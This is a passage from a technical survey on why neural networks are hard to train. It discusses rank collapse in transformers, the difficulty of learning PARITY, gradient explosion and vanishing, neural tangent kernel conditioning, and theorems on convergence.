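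The post-norm model trained stably for all 40,000 steps with a maximum learning rate of 0.0006, but collapsed near step 2,644 with a maximum of 0.0008. Within about ten steps, gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those in later layers changed much less. In collapsed runs at higher learning rates, the loss stayed close to that of a model that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency.

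The runs at both learning rates used the same initialisation scheme, so the high similarity at the start made the model vulnerable but did not determine whether it would collapse. Wang and colleagues do not know what makes similarity rise suddenly at a particular step.

### Fresh random weights in every layer

Much earlier mathematical work on clustering tokens assumed that every layer has the same weights. It was unclear whether the tokens would still converge if each layer moved them in a different random way. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, studied post-norm networks that consist only of attention, with independent random weights in every layer and head. In the limit of many small steps, the tokens follow a random process in which depth acts as time. If the dimension is large and attention is close to uniform, their average similarity u follows the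 logistic equation

du/dt = u(1 − u)

so it approaches 1 exponentially, even though the weights are different in every layer.

With L layers, H heads and a step size of η, the total time is about η²L/H. For one head and η = 1/√L, this time is about 1 at any depth, which agrees with Noci and colleagues' result that this scaling prevents collapse. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) develops a theory of the same scaling with independent random weights.

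Koubbi and colleagues also find that more concentrated attention slows the clustering, because different positions copy different tokens instead of sharing an average. When all tokens start equally similar to one another, concentration delays the convergence but does not prevent it. The theory covers only the forward pass, so it does not account for how concentrated attention damages training.

### Long sequences, random tokens and causal masks

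Giorlandino and Goldt's formulas are exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely wide tokens. They also assume independent random embeddings, so all pairs of tokens start out equally similar. Real text repeats words, which makes some pairs identical before position information is added. Even so, the predicted similarity closely matched measurements in untrained BERT models given sequences from TinyStories.

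Feed-forward layers with tanh units can also keep the similarity between tokens below 1 at any depth, but only if their weights are in the chaotic phase, where gradients explode.

The theory only partly fits causal models, which include most language models. An early position averages over just a few tokens, so two numbers are not enough to describe the sequence. Giorlandino and Goldt compared the formulas with an untrained 50-layer causal model on sequences of about 200 tokens and found the predictions inaccurate for the first 50 tokens but accurate for the last 50. Rank collapse in such a model therefore affects the sequence unevenly, appearing among the later tokens.

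## Functions that a network can express but training does not find

Training can fail to find a function that the network can express, even when gradients have a workable size in every layer. The standard example is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so the network must use every bit.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that transformers cannot represent PARITY if they use hard attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions. Ordinary softmax attention averages over all n positions, so changing one bit typically changes the output by only about 1/n. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) shows that a softmax transformer can nevertheless compute PARITY for strings of any length.

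### A transformer that computes PARITY

Chiang and Cholak's network has two layers. In the first, the query and key weights are zero, so attention is uniform and gives every position the value k/n, where k is the number of ones. Three ReLU units then compare k with each position's own number i:

[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n

The result is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else. The second layer only has to determine whether k is odd or even. One attention head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. The first head's average minus the second's is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. For even n, the size of this difference is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how unevenly each head weights odd and even positions.

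The network made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its output probabilities were close to 0.5. With c = 1 and n = 100, the final sigmoid turns outputs of ±0.00015 into probabilities of 0.50004 and 0.49996. Layer normalisation can correct this. It subtracts the mean of each vector's entries and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is zero, the division can enlarge even a tiny output to full size, so the probabilities can be made as close to 0 or 1 as desired at every length.

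Chiang and Cholak then tried to train transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings. None learned PARITY, and many other settings failed too. To show why training misses the constructed solution, they varied the single weight that produces k/n, whose correct value is 1. The loss oscillated rapidly on both sides of 1.

The construction explains the oscillation. If the weight is 1.002 and a string has 500 ones, the network marks position 501 instead of 500 and gives the wrong answer. If the weight is 1.004, it marks position 502 and gives the right answer again. The loss has steep slopes near the solution, but they change direction so often that following them does not lead to a weight of 1.

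Rumelhart and colleagues showed in 1986 that gradient descent can train a randomly initialised feed-forward network to compute PARITY for strings of one fixed length, as Chiang and Cholak point out.

### Sensitivity and isolated solutions

The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. The table compares PARITY with two other functions on strings of 100 bits. FIRST returns the first bit, and MAJORITY returns whether there are more ones than zeros.

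| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings that no single flip affects |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 100 | none |
| FIRST | 1 | none |
| MAJORITY | 8 | 84% |

MAJORITY is sensitive only at strings with 50 or 51 ones, where about half the possible flips change the answer.

Hahn and Rofin (2024) linked sensitivity to training in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* Since attention dilutes a single flip to about 1/n, a transformer that computes PARITY has to amplify the change, either with large weights or by dividing by a very small standard deviation in layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin multiply the largest such amplification in each layer to get a quantity they call the blowup, and prove that

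C · (average of blowup²) ≥ S/√(n log n) − H/n

Here S is the average sensitivity, H is the number of heads and C grows with the size of the weights. For PARITY, the first term on the right is about 5 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000, so the weights or the blowup must keep growing with input length. For FIRST and MAJORITY, this term stays bounded.

A large blowup is fragile, because a small random change to the weights usually moves a vector away from the point where its variance is nearly zero. Hahn and Rofin's main theorem quantifies this fragility for a transformer that computes PARITY with outputs of 1 and −1. If a random change of fixed size, however small, is added to the weights, the mean squared change in the output reaches nearly 1 or more as the strings get longer, provided the network is wide enough. A network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 1, so the altered network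 is about as useful as guessing.

The order of the limits matters. The size of the change is fixed first, and the strings then grow long enough for that change to do damage. At any fixed length, a small enough change may be harmless.

Hahn and Rofin's experiments are consistent with this. They trained each transformer on strings of a single length, between 4 and 30 bits, and kept only the runs that reached a low error. For PARITY, the solutions became steadily more fragile as length increased. For FIRST and MAJORITY, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. At 25 bits, 39 PARITY runs succeeded, and in these the loss fell suddenly just as fragility rose. Training can therefore find fragile solutions when strings are short.

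Transformers show the same preference when the training data do not fully determine the function. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on some of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, labelled by a random function. Across all the strings, the function the networks learned had lower average sensitivity than the true one. New transformers trained on this learned function also had less fragile solutions than those trained on the true function.

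These results describe the shape of the loss around solutions but not how training proceeds, which Hahn and Rofin list as a limitation. A narrow minimum is hard for training to find only if the surrounding gradients do not lead to it.

### Sensitivity in random transformers

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study random transformers instead of solutions. They draw the weights uniformly from a bounded region, or from a sufficiently narrow normal distribution. The network accepts a string if its output is at least a fixed positive margin ξ, and rejects it if the output is at most −ξ. Outputs in between count as neither.

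For a network of width D with L layers and ε = 0, they prove that with probability 1, all sufficiently large lengths N have at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings that no single flip affects.

The proof first estimates the probability that layer normalisation amplifies strongly for a single string. Strong amplification requires the layer's input, a vector of D numbers, to have a tiny standard deviation r. The random biases make this improbable, because the vector's components in D − 1 independent directions must all be close to zero. The probability of this is of order r to the power D − 1, so at a width of D = 512, halving r divides it by about 2⁵¹¹.

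Kövér and colleagues bound the effect of a flip by multiplying the amplification for the original string by that for the flipped string and dividing by N. If the total amplification stays below √N by a factor of a small power of N, the effect tends to zero as N grows. Once the effect is smaller than 2ξ, the flip cannot change an accepted string into a rejected one. They add up the probabilities of failure over all flips and polynomially many strings. The total over all lengths is finite, so with probability 1 the argument fails for only finitely many lengths.

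For both PARITY and FIRST, every input string has at least one bit whose flip changes the output. The weights that compute either function with margin ξ at all lengths therefore form a set of measure zero, so a random draw has zero probability of landing in it. Average sensitivity would not have ruled out FIRST, because FIRST has the lowest average sensitivity possible for a function whose output always depends on some bit.

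MAJORITY has exponentially many unaffected strings, so the theorem does not exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights computing MAJORITY have positive volume, but they have not proved it. The theorem excludes any function without enough unaffected strings, but nobody has shown that having enough of them is sufficient for learning.

They also measured the sensitivity of untrained networks on strings of 100 bits, using 500 networks for each of four initialisations, including two versions of the Xavier rule. Most strings had sensitivity at or near zero under all four initialisations. After training, networks had the correct sensitivities for FIRST and MAJORITY but not for PARITY.

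### From measure zero to unlearnable

Kövér and colleagues describe functions like PARITY and FIRST as "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs, but their theorem is about random weights, and training changes the weights. They use a Bayesian argument to apply the theorem to trained networks. If training amounts to reweighting the random starting networks by how well they fit the data, it cannot give any probability to a set of networks that had none before. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian.

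A theorem about gradient descent gives a more direct link. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, asked whether one update can move a set of starting weights with positive volume into a set of measure zero. In their example of how this can happen, the loss equals θ² when θ is outside the range from −2 to 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update is θ − 0.5 · 2θ = 0, so every starting point outside that range lands on zero. With a learning rate of 0.25, the update halves θ instead.

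They prove that, for almost all learning rates, this collapse cannot happen in networks of fully connected, convolutional or attention layers with the usual nonlinearities. If the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, gradient descent therefore has probability zero of entering a given set of measure zero after any finite number of steps. The theorem as stated does not mention layer normalisation or Adam, so it does not fully cover the transformers in these experiments.

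Even a complete version of this argument would not show that PARITY is unlearnable. If the loss is θ² and the learning rate is 0.25, each update halves θ, so training never reaches the minimum at zero exactly but gets as close as desired. The exact solution of a linear regression is also a single point, which has measure zero, yet gradient descent finds a good fit without difficulty. PARITY could still be learned if weights near the exact solution are good enough, which depends on the input length.

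For any fixed input length, the set of weights that compute PARITY can have positive volume. If a network classifies every string of 1,000 bits correctly by a nonzero margin, slightly different weights will also classify them all correctly, because the output changes continuously with the weights (as long as no layer divides by exactly zero). In Chiang and Cholak's construction, the weight that should be 1 can be off by about 0.001 for typical strings of 1,000 bits, and by about 0.000001 for strings of a million bits. It has to be exactly 1 only if the network must work at every length.

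Length also explains why the theorem excludes FIRST, which transformers learn reliably on strings of moderate length. For a network with D = 512 and L = 6, the guaranteed number of unaffected strings is about N^37.6. For strings shorter than about 310 bits, this number exceeds the total number of strings, so the guarantee cannot hold. The actual threshold may be far higher, since it also depends on the margin and the size of the weights.

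Chiang and Cholak's transformers learned FIRST, but those trained on strings of 10 bits were hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000. If the first position's score is 5 higher than all the others, it gets 94% of the attention among 10 positions but only 13% among 1,000. Multiplying all scores by log n, where n is the length of the string, corrected this in their experiments. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that such scaling in the first layer does not help with PARITY.

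The choice of ε matters even more. Practical implementations always use a positive ε, which limits how much layer normalisation can amplify. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with a positive ε, no choice of weights can compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin at all lengths. The result applies to both MAJORITY and PARITY. But in their experiments, which used a small positive ε, the networks still learned MAJORITY but not PARITY, so a limit at infinite length cannot explain the difference.

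Requiring a margin has a similar effect. If no margin is required, Chiang and Cholak's network computes PARITY at every input length even without layer normalisation, although its confidence falls as the input gets longer.

Small errors do much less damage to a solution for MAJORITY than to one for PARITY. Suppose a network decides MAJORITY by checking whether the share of ones is above 0.5, and training leaves the threshold at 0.498. On strings of 1,000 bits, it is wrong only when there are 499 or 500 ones, which is about 5% of the time. An error of 0.002 in Chiang and Cholak's PARITY weight makes nearly every answer wrong. An approximate solution to MAJORITY already has a low loss, and reducing the error lowers it further. An approximate solution to PARITY may be no better than guessing, so gradient descent may barely lower the loss by moving closer to the exact weight.

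### Linear regions in ReLU networks

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions where the pattern of on and off units stays the same, and it computes one linear function in each region. The number of these linear regions is a common measure of expressive capacity, and random networks have far fewer than the maximum.

A deep network can compute a function with a very large number of linear regions. Two ReLU units can compute 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Each further layer of this kind folds the result again, which doubles the number of linear regions. Twenty layers, with 40 units in total, give 2²⁰ regions, or about a million.

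Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bounded the average number in random networks. For inputs with d dimensions, they prove that the number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T × number of units)ᵈ / d!

where T depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases, but not directly on depth. A related estimate for the whole input space leaves out T. With one input and 40 units, it gives about 40 pieces instead of a million.

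The bound does not limit the folding network to a small number of regions, because the network's slope doubles at every layer and reaches about a million after 20 layers. A unit creates many regions only if its input crosses its threshold many times, which requires either large gradients or precisely coordinated ones. For networks with He initialisation, Hanin and Rolnick control T through β, the same sum of reciprocal widths that governs how much gradients vary between random draws. The conditions that keep gradients stable therefore also keep the number of regions small.

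Training did not raise the number of regions much. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in two-dimensional slices through MNIST images, where a network with three layers of 20 units should start with about 60²/2 = 1,800. Over 20 passes through the data, the count dipped slightly and then recovered. It also stayed near its initial value when the networks had to memorise random labels, which more regions would help them do. This evidence is experimental, because nothing guarantees that T stays bounded during training.

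The MNIST networks show that a network can learn a useful function with a small number of regions. The maximum number is therefore a poor guide to what training produces. Beshkov cites this work when noting that even if a ReLU network with the desired shape exists, gradient descent may not be able to reach it consistently.

### Gradients that are the same for every target

In a harder version of parity, the label depends on the parity of an unknown subset of the d input bits. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and the network has to learn the correct one from labelled examples. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is wide enough to represent all of these functions. At around d = 30, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

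They explain this by asking how much the gradient depends on which subset is correct. With a squared-error loss, the gradient has one part that involves only the network and another that measures the correlation between the target h and the derivative of the network's output p:

∇F = E[p ∇p] − E[h ∇p]

Here E is the average over inputs, and G² is the mean square of ∇p. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so they act like perpendicular directions, and the squared correlations of ∇p with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most G². Their average is therefore at most G²/2ᵈ, for any architecture and any weights.

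For d = 30, the part of the gradient that identifies the target is typically at most G/32,768 in size. The rest of the gradient can be workable in size, but it is the same for every target. Sampling noise in a batch of B random examples is roughly G/√B, so reducing it to G/32,768 takes about a billion examples per step.

This explanation does not apply to the transformers that failed on PARITY, because all the bits count in that task and so there is only one possible target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the random choice of subset, and say that a suitable LSTM can solve the full parity.

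Uninformative gradients do not completely prove that training will fail either. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the unknown parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time with small batches and a carefully constructed initialisation that does not depend on the target. Small batches help because their gradients still contain the exact labels of a few examples, which averaging over more examples would obscure. The result shows that suitable starting weights exist, but it does not show that ordinary training succeeds, because the usual random starting weights lack this construction.

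### Intermediate labels and step-by-step output

Parity becomes much easier to learn when the training data include intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The target was the parity of the k slopes. When they trained the whole network on this target alone, it learned for k = 1 and k = 2 but failed completely at k = 3, even after 20,000 steps. When they also supplied the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough for every k they tested.

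The architecture was the same in both cases, so the network could express the same functions, but the extra labels changed the gradient. Without them, at k = 3, the useful part of the gradient for the image-reading layers was tiny compared with the noise between examples. A label for each image gives those layers a direct signal.

A transformer can similarly write out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each new answer depends on only two bits, the previous answer and the next input, so its sensitivity is at most 2 for strings of any length. Hahn and Rofin trained an encoder-decoder transformer in this way and found that its solutions stayed robust to small weight changes on strings of up to about 300 bits. They cite earlier work in which transformers learned PARITY easily with such intermediate steps.

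Average sensitivity separates the easy version of the task from the hard one, but Kövér and colleagues' theorem does not, because it also excludes the parity of two bits for a single pass over long enough inputs.

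## What stable gradients at the start predict about training

Stable gradients at initialisation make successful training more likely, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Transformers can train even when their query and key gradients nearly vanish at initialisation, and half of Shamir's perfectly stable chains never reach their target.

### Exploding gradients and low training error

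Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, trained fully connected networks with 51 layers of 100 units on CIFAR-10. They first needed a measure of gradient explosion that does not depend on how each layer's output is scaled. If one layer multiplies its output by ten and the next divides it by ten, the network computes the same function, but the Jacobians change. Rescaling every layer this way can make the Jacobians of any trainable network grow exponentially without affecting training, if each layer's step size changes to match.

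Their measure, the gradient scale coefficient, is the relative change in the loss when a layer's output changes by a small relative amount in a random direction. The table gives the coefficient across the whole network, measured at initialisation with random inputs, alongside the training error on CIFAR-10. SELU is a nonlinearity designed to keep signals at a steady size.

| Network | Coefficient | Error with one step size | Error with a step size for each layer |
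|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, He rule | 1.5 | 19.2% | 31.5% |
| tanh, Xavier rule | 1.3 | 16.2% | 23.4% |
| SELU | 6.4 | 1.8% | 0.24% |
| tanh with layer normalisation | 72 | 17.5% | 1.9% |
| tanh with batch normalisation | 94 | 23.8% | 12.3% |
| ReLU with batch normalisation | 5,728 | 76.7% | 34.8% |
| ReLU, "looks-linear" start | 1.0 | 0.008% | 0.002% |

The tanh network with layer normalisation has exploding gradients, which grow by about 9% per layer. With suitable step sizes, it still reached a much lower training error than the plain tanh network, whose gradients are stable. Among the four networks with exploding gradients, however, those with larger coefficients had higher errors.

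Philipp and colleagues argue that stability has a drawback in each of the plain networks. In the ReLU network, different inputs produce nearly the same signals in late layers, and in the tanh network, the signals shrink until every unit is almost linear. The looks-linear initialisation avoids the first problem by pairing ReLU units so that max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, which makes each layer begin as an orthogonal matrix. The network therefore starts with dynamical isometry, and it had the lowest error in the table.

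### Vanishing curvature and adaptive optimisers

A small gradient does not by itself make training slow. If we divide the loss by a million, gradient descent takes the same path with a learning rate a million times larger. Training a deep network is difficult because no single learning rate suits the whole path.

In a chain of 50 single linear units whose weights all start at 0.5, with an input of 1 and a target of 1, the initial gradient for each weight is about 0.5⁴⁹, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Near the solution where every weight is 1, the loss curves so steeply that gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 0.04. At that rate, gradient descent needs more than 10¹⁴ steps to leave the flat region where it starts. This calculation uses a bound from *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods* (Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues, 2021).

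They show that second derivatives vanish along with gradients in randomly initialised chains. The second derivative of the loss with respect to two different weights contains the product of all the other weights, so it is about as small as the gradient. The second derivative with respect to the same weight twice contains the square of such a product, so it is far smaller. The loss surface is therefore a nearly flat saddle, which curves slightly up in some directions and slightly down in others. Stochastic gradient descent takes longer to escape a saddle when the downward curvature is smaller. In experiments on wider networks, they found the same vanishing when depth grew faster than width, even with He initialisation.

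RMSprop, an optimiser related to Adam, changes each weight by

−η g / √v

where g is the weight's current gradient and v is a running average of recent values of g². If every gradient is multiplied by a constant c, both g and √v change by the same factor, and the step stays the same. In the example above, a learning rate of 0.01 moves each weight by roughly 0.01 per step, so the weights get from 0.5 to 1 in about 50 steps instead of 10¹⁴. (Practical versions add a small constant to √v, which limits the correction for extremely small gradients.)

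Orvieto and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 128 layers of only 32 units each on pictures of clothing. RMSprop trained it successfully from He initialisation, while stochastic gradient descent had difficulty leaving the initial plateau. They also used RMSprop to train a 500-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 after removing its skip connections and normalisation. Whether a vanishing gradient at initialisation predicts failure therefore depends on the optimiser.

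### What rescaling cannot restore

Dividing by the gradient's size corrects a shrinkage that affects all its components equally. A product of random matrices usually shrinks some directions far more than others. If the Jacobian has singular values sᵢ, the gradient that arrives at an early layer is

g = Σᵢ sᵢaᵢvᵢ

where aᵢ is the component of the output gradient in the i-th direction and vᵢ is the corresponding direction at the early layer. Multiplying g by a constant leaves the ratios between its terms unchanged. If only s₁ differs from zero, two output gradients with the same a₁ produce the same g, and no later operation can tell them apart. RMSprop rescales each weight separately, but a direction vᵢ typically involves many weights, so this does not isolate the weak terms. In deep Gaussian networks, many of these terms are also so small that rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic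 hide them.

Noise sets another limit. Suppose a weight's gradient has a true mean s and random variation with standard deviation σ from one batch to the next. Then v is about s² + σ², and the average step has size

ηs / √(s² + σ²)

which is close to ηs/σ when s is much smaller than σ. Each step also contains a random part of about η. After T steps, the useful movement adds up to Tηs/σ and the random movement to about √T · η, so the useful part dominates only after about (σ/s)² steps. For s/σ = 0.001, that is a million steps. Scaling up the gradient changes s and σ equally, so it does not help, and the same applies to the tiny informative part of the gradient in the parity problem.

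In Philipp and colleagues' experiments, the noise came from batch normalisation. With 1,000 examples in a batch, its estimates of the mean and variance have a relative error of about 1/√1000, or 3%, and the ReLU network with batch normalisation amplifies relative changes thousands of times. The network's training error stayed above 89% at this batch size, about the level of guessing, and the results in the table required the full dataset at every step.

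Gradients can also lose their usefulness without changing size. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) finds that in deep ReLU networks without skip connections, gradients increasingly resemble white noise as depth grows. A step that helps on one input is then a poor guide to what helps on nearby inputs. The paper analyses networks at initialisation and leaves open how these noise-like gradients affect training.

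### The neural tangent kernel

The size of one gradient does not show whether a network can fit several examples at once. The neural tangent kernel measures how their gradients interact. For a network with one output f(x) and weights θ, it is

Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

Take the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at two inputs, x and x′. Their inner product determines how much a gradient step that raises the output for x′ also changes the output for x. Let Θ be the matrix of these inner products for all pairs of training examples, and let e be the list of errors on those examples. With a squared-error loss and a small learning rate η, one step changes e by approximately −ηΘe.

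In an infinitely wide network with suitable scaling, Θ stays constant throughout training. The errors then separate into independent combinations, one for each eigenvalue λᵢ of Θ, and each shrinks as exp(−ηλᵢt) after t steps. The largest eigenvalue limits η to about 2/λₘₐₓ, so the slowest combination takes a number of steps proportional to the condition number

κ = λₘₐₓ/λₘᵢₙ

With two examples whose gradients have length 1 and overlap c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, and κ is their ratio. For c = 0.9, κ is 19. For c = 0.999, it is 1,999, and the network is slow to learn different labels for the two examples because almost every step moves both outputs together. Doubling all the gradients multiplies both eigenvalues by four and leaves κ unchanged. In this theory, gradient size therefore determines the right learning rate, but training speed depends on how similar the gradients are between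 examples.

### Fast training without generalisation

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) calculates κ for very wide and deep networks in each phase of mean-field theory. It also calculates a trained network's average output on new inputs. The table shows the results for fully connected tanh networks with l layers and m training examples.

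| Phase | Gradients at the start | Condition number | Average output for new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, χ < 1 | vanish | grows roughly as (1/χ)ˡ | still depends on the data |
| Critical, χ = 1 | neither vanish nor explode exponentially | approaches (m + 2)/2 | shrinks as 1/l |
| Chaotic, χ > 1 | explode | approaches 1 | shrinks exponentially |

In the ordered phase, all the examples have nearly the same gradient, so training slows exponentially with depth. With χ = 0.9, about 22 extra layers make it ten times slower. At χ = 1 with 1,000 examples, κ levels off near 501 as depth increases.

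The chaotic phase has the best condition number despite its exploding gradients. Each example's gradient becomes very large, while its overlap with any other example's gradient stays bounded. The network can therefore fit each example almost independently, provided the learning rate falls exponentially with depth, but what it learns about one example barely affects its output for another. Xiao and colleagues compare such networks to hash functions, which assign unrelated outputs to similar inputs.

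They tested this on convolutional networks with 400 combinations of depth and weight variance, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a learning rate calculated for each network. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only about 10% on new images, the same as guessing. They also report that Philipp and colleagues' deep tanh networks trained but failed to generalise.

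These results seem to contradict Schoenholz and colleagues, who found that deep chaotic networks do not train. The learning rate may explain the difference, since Philipp and colleagues note that the earlier experiments did not use a separate learning rate for each layer. For ReLU networks, Xiao and colleagues find that adding skip connections makes gradients explode but does not change how κ depends on depth, so exploding gradients need not slow training if the learning rate is adjusted for them.

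The kernel also partly explains why very deep convolutional networks that start at χ = 1 generalise poorly. Without an averaging layer at the end, their kernel approaches that of a fully connected network as depth grows, so the benefit of convolution disappears.

*Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) surveys ways to rank networks without training them. It includes κ as a score and reports that networks with lower κ tend to have higher test accuracy. This pattern can hold among ordinary designs but not in general, because deep chaotic networks have a nearly perfect κ and do no better than guessing on new data.

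Xiao and colleagues note that real networks often depart from the theory because they are too narrow, use large learning rates or scale their parameters differently. In those networks the kernel changes during training, so its initial condition number may be a poor guide to later progress.

### The best start is biased towards one class

In *When Bias Meets Trainability*, Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2026) prove that very wide, untrained classifiers at the critical point tend to assign almost every input to the same class. That class depends on the random weights.

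The cause is the growing correlation between inputs. Let γ be the variance of an output's average across random draws, divided by its variance across inputs for a fixed draw. For initially unrelated inputs, the correlation is

c = γ/(1 + γ)

so γ grows without limit as c approaches 1. With two classes, the fraction of inputs assigned to the first is Φ(√γ · δ), where δ is a standard normal variable that depends on the draw and Φ is the normal distribution function. In a ReLU network with He weights and 100 layers, c is about 0.996 and γ about 250. One class then receives over 99% of the inputs in nearly nine out of ten random draws.

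Bassi and colleagues trained tanh networks on a two-class version of the clothing pictures. Networks initialised at the critical point began strongly biased towards one class, but they lost this bias early and learned fastest. Networks with a neutral start, which gave both classes equal shares, performed poorly. In tanh networks, neutral starts occur only in the chaotic phase, where gradients explode, so this result does not show that bias helps training. Networks in the ordered phase start just as biased as those at the critical point, but their gradients vanish and the bias persists.

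Because of this bias, an average gradient can also hide large differences between classes. In deep ReLU networks with exploding gradients, Bassi and colleagues found that the gradient for the favoured class was numerically zero, while the gradients for other classes exploded. They warn that short trial runs can mislead researchers choosing training settings, because the results may still reflect the initial bias.

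### Instability that appears during training

A calculation at initialisation cannot detect a problem that training creates. For example, Xie and colleagues' unconstrained hyper-connections started with a gain of exactly 1 and became unstable thousands of training steps later. Linear recurrences with long memories can also have stable gradients across the time steps of a sequence and still be too sensitive to small changes in their weights.

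Hajra (2026), in *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability*, studied a small GPT-2 language model trained on books. The largest attention scores (logits) grew during training, and grew more on longer sequences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, training was stable with sequences of 512 tokens but diverged at about 2,000 and 8,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, it was stable at both longer lengths. Stable gradients at the start would not have indicated which of the longer runs would diverge, since that depended only on the number format.

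Large scores are sensitive to rounding because softmax exponentiates them. Bfloat16 rounds scores between 128 and 256 to the nearest whole number. The resulting error can be as large as 0.5, which changes the score's exponential by up to 65%.

Hajra traces the growth to a mismatch in rank. If each token depends on many of its close neighbours, the ideal attention matrix is a band along the diagonal, and its rank grows with the sequence length n. The score matrix has rank at most d, the number of entries in a query, which was 64 in these models. Softmax can still produce a good approximation, but trained networks reached it with larger and larger scores. An earlier existence theorem shows that d needs to grow only with log n to approximate such patterns. But small errors at positions that should have zero attention can add up over a long sequence, and the theorem does not describe the scores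 that training produces.

Several experiments support this explanation. With sequences of about 2,000 tokens, raising d from 64 to 256 stopped the growth and stabilised training. Restricting one of the 12 heads to nearby tokens kept training stable for the 20,000 steps tested, even with sequences of 32,000 tokens. Randomly blocking 90% of the connections between nearby tokens also prevented the instability, but blocking 10% or 50% did not. Rank is not the whole cause, because the head with the highest effective rank attended mostly to the previous token and had much smaller scores than some other heads.

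Larger models became unstable more often. With sequences of about 4,000 tokens, none of the four runs at 6.5 million parameters became unstable, but two of the four did at 35 million, and all four did at both 100 million and 734 million.

### Theorems that reach the end of training

Proofs that training succeeds often bound the smallest eigenvalue, λₘᵢₙ, of the neural tangent kernel. With a squared-error loss and infinitely small steps, the squared length of the error falls at a rate of at least 2λₘᵢₙ. If λₘᵢₙ stays above a fixed positive number throughout training, the loss falls exponentially to zero.

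In a sufficiently wide network, random weights make λₘᵢₙ positive at the start with high probability. When more units share the required change in the output, each unit's weights change less, so they stay close to their starting values and λₘᵢₙ stays positive. This argument links initialisation to successful training, but the required widths can be enormous. *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (Jakhmola, 2025) compares earlier theorems for n training examples. A theorem for a single hidden layer of ReLU units requires a width of order n⁶, and one for deep ReLU networks requires at least order n¹⁴. For 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, these widths are 10¹⁸ and at least 10⁴² units. Another theorem requires only about n units, but the nonlinearity must be smooth.

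Jakhmola's theorem covers many architectures and requires only as many parameters as there are output values in the training set. It states that with infinitely small steps and a squared-error loss, the loss falls exponentially with probability 1. But the rate is the smallest λₘᵢₙ that occurs during the run, and the theorem gives no lower limit for it. Shamir's chain with Gaussian weights has enough parameters to meet the theorem's condition, yet gradient descent almost always needs exponentially many steps to train it. The proof also has a gap, because it shows only that the kernel is invertible with probability 1 at any one chosen time. The kernel could still fail to be invertible at some moment during the run.

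*When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies narrow networks with one hidden layer, a single output and a smooth nonlinearity such as tanh. The hidden layer has at least 2n/d units, where n is the number of training inputs and d is the number of entries in each. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 numbers each, 34 units meet this minimum. The units start in pairs with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so the initial output is zero for every input.

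If the initial weights are paired so that the network's output starts at zero, a solution with zero training loss provably exists arbitrarily close to the starting hidden weights. Small changes to these weights can change the outputs in any desired proportion, and larger outgoing weights then scale the outputs to the correct size. Unlike most existence results, this one places the solution near a random start, at least for the hidden weights. The argument fails with ordinary unpaired weights because the initial output is not zero, and the larger outgoing weights scale it up along with the useful change.

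Zhang and colleagues then constrain training so that the hidden weights stay within a distance ε of their initial values and the outgoing weights stay within set limits. They prove that every point satisfying the standard conditions for an optimum under these constraints has a loss of order ε² or less. They expect projected gradient descent, which returns the weights to the allowed region after each step, to reach such a point, but they do not prove this or bound how long it would take.

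In experiments on synthetic data, ordinary training failed in narrow networks, often at points where the Jacobian had become singular, while the constrained method reached a low loss at every width. Another experiment applied the method to the last block of an 18-layer residual network on a subset of ImageNet. With 64 channels in that block, the network's test accuracy was close to that of the standard version with 512, while ordinary training did worse with 64.
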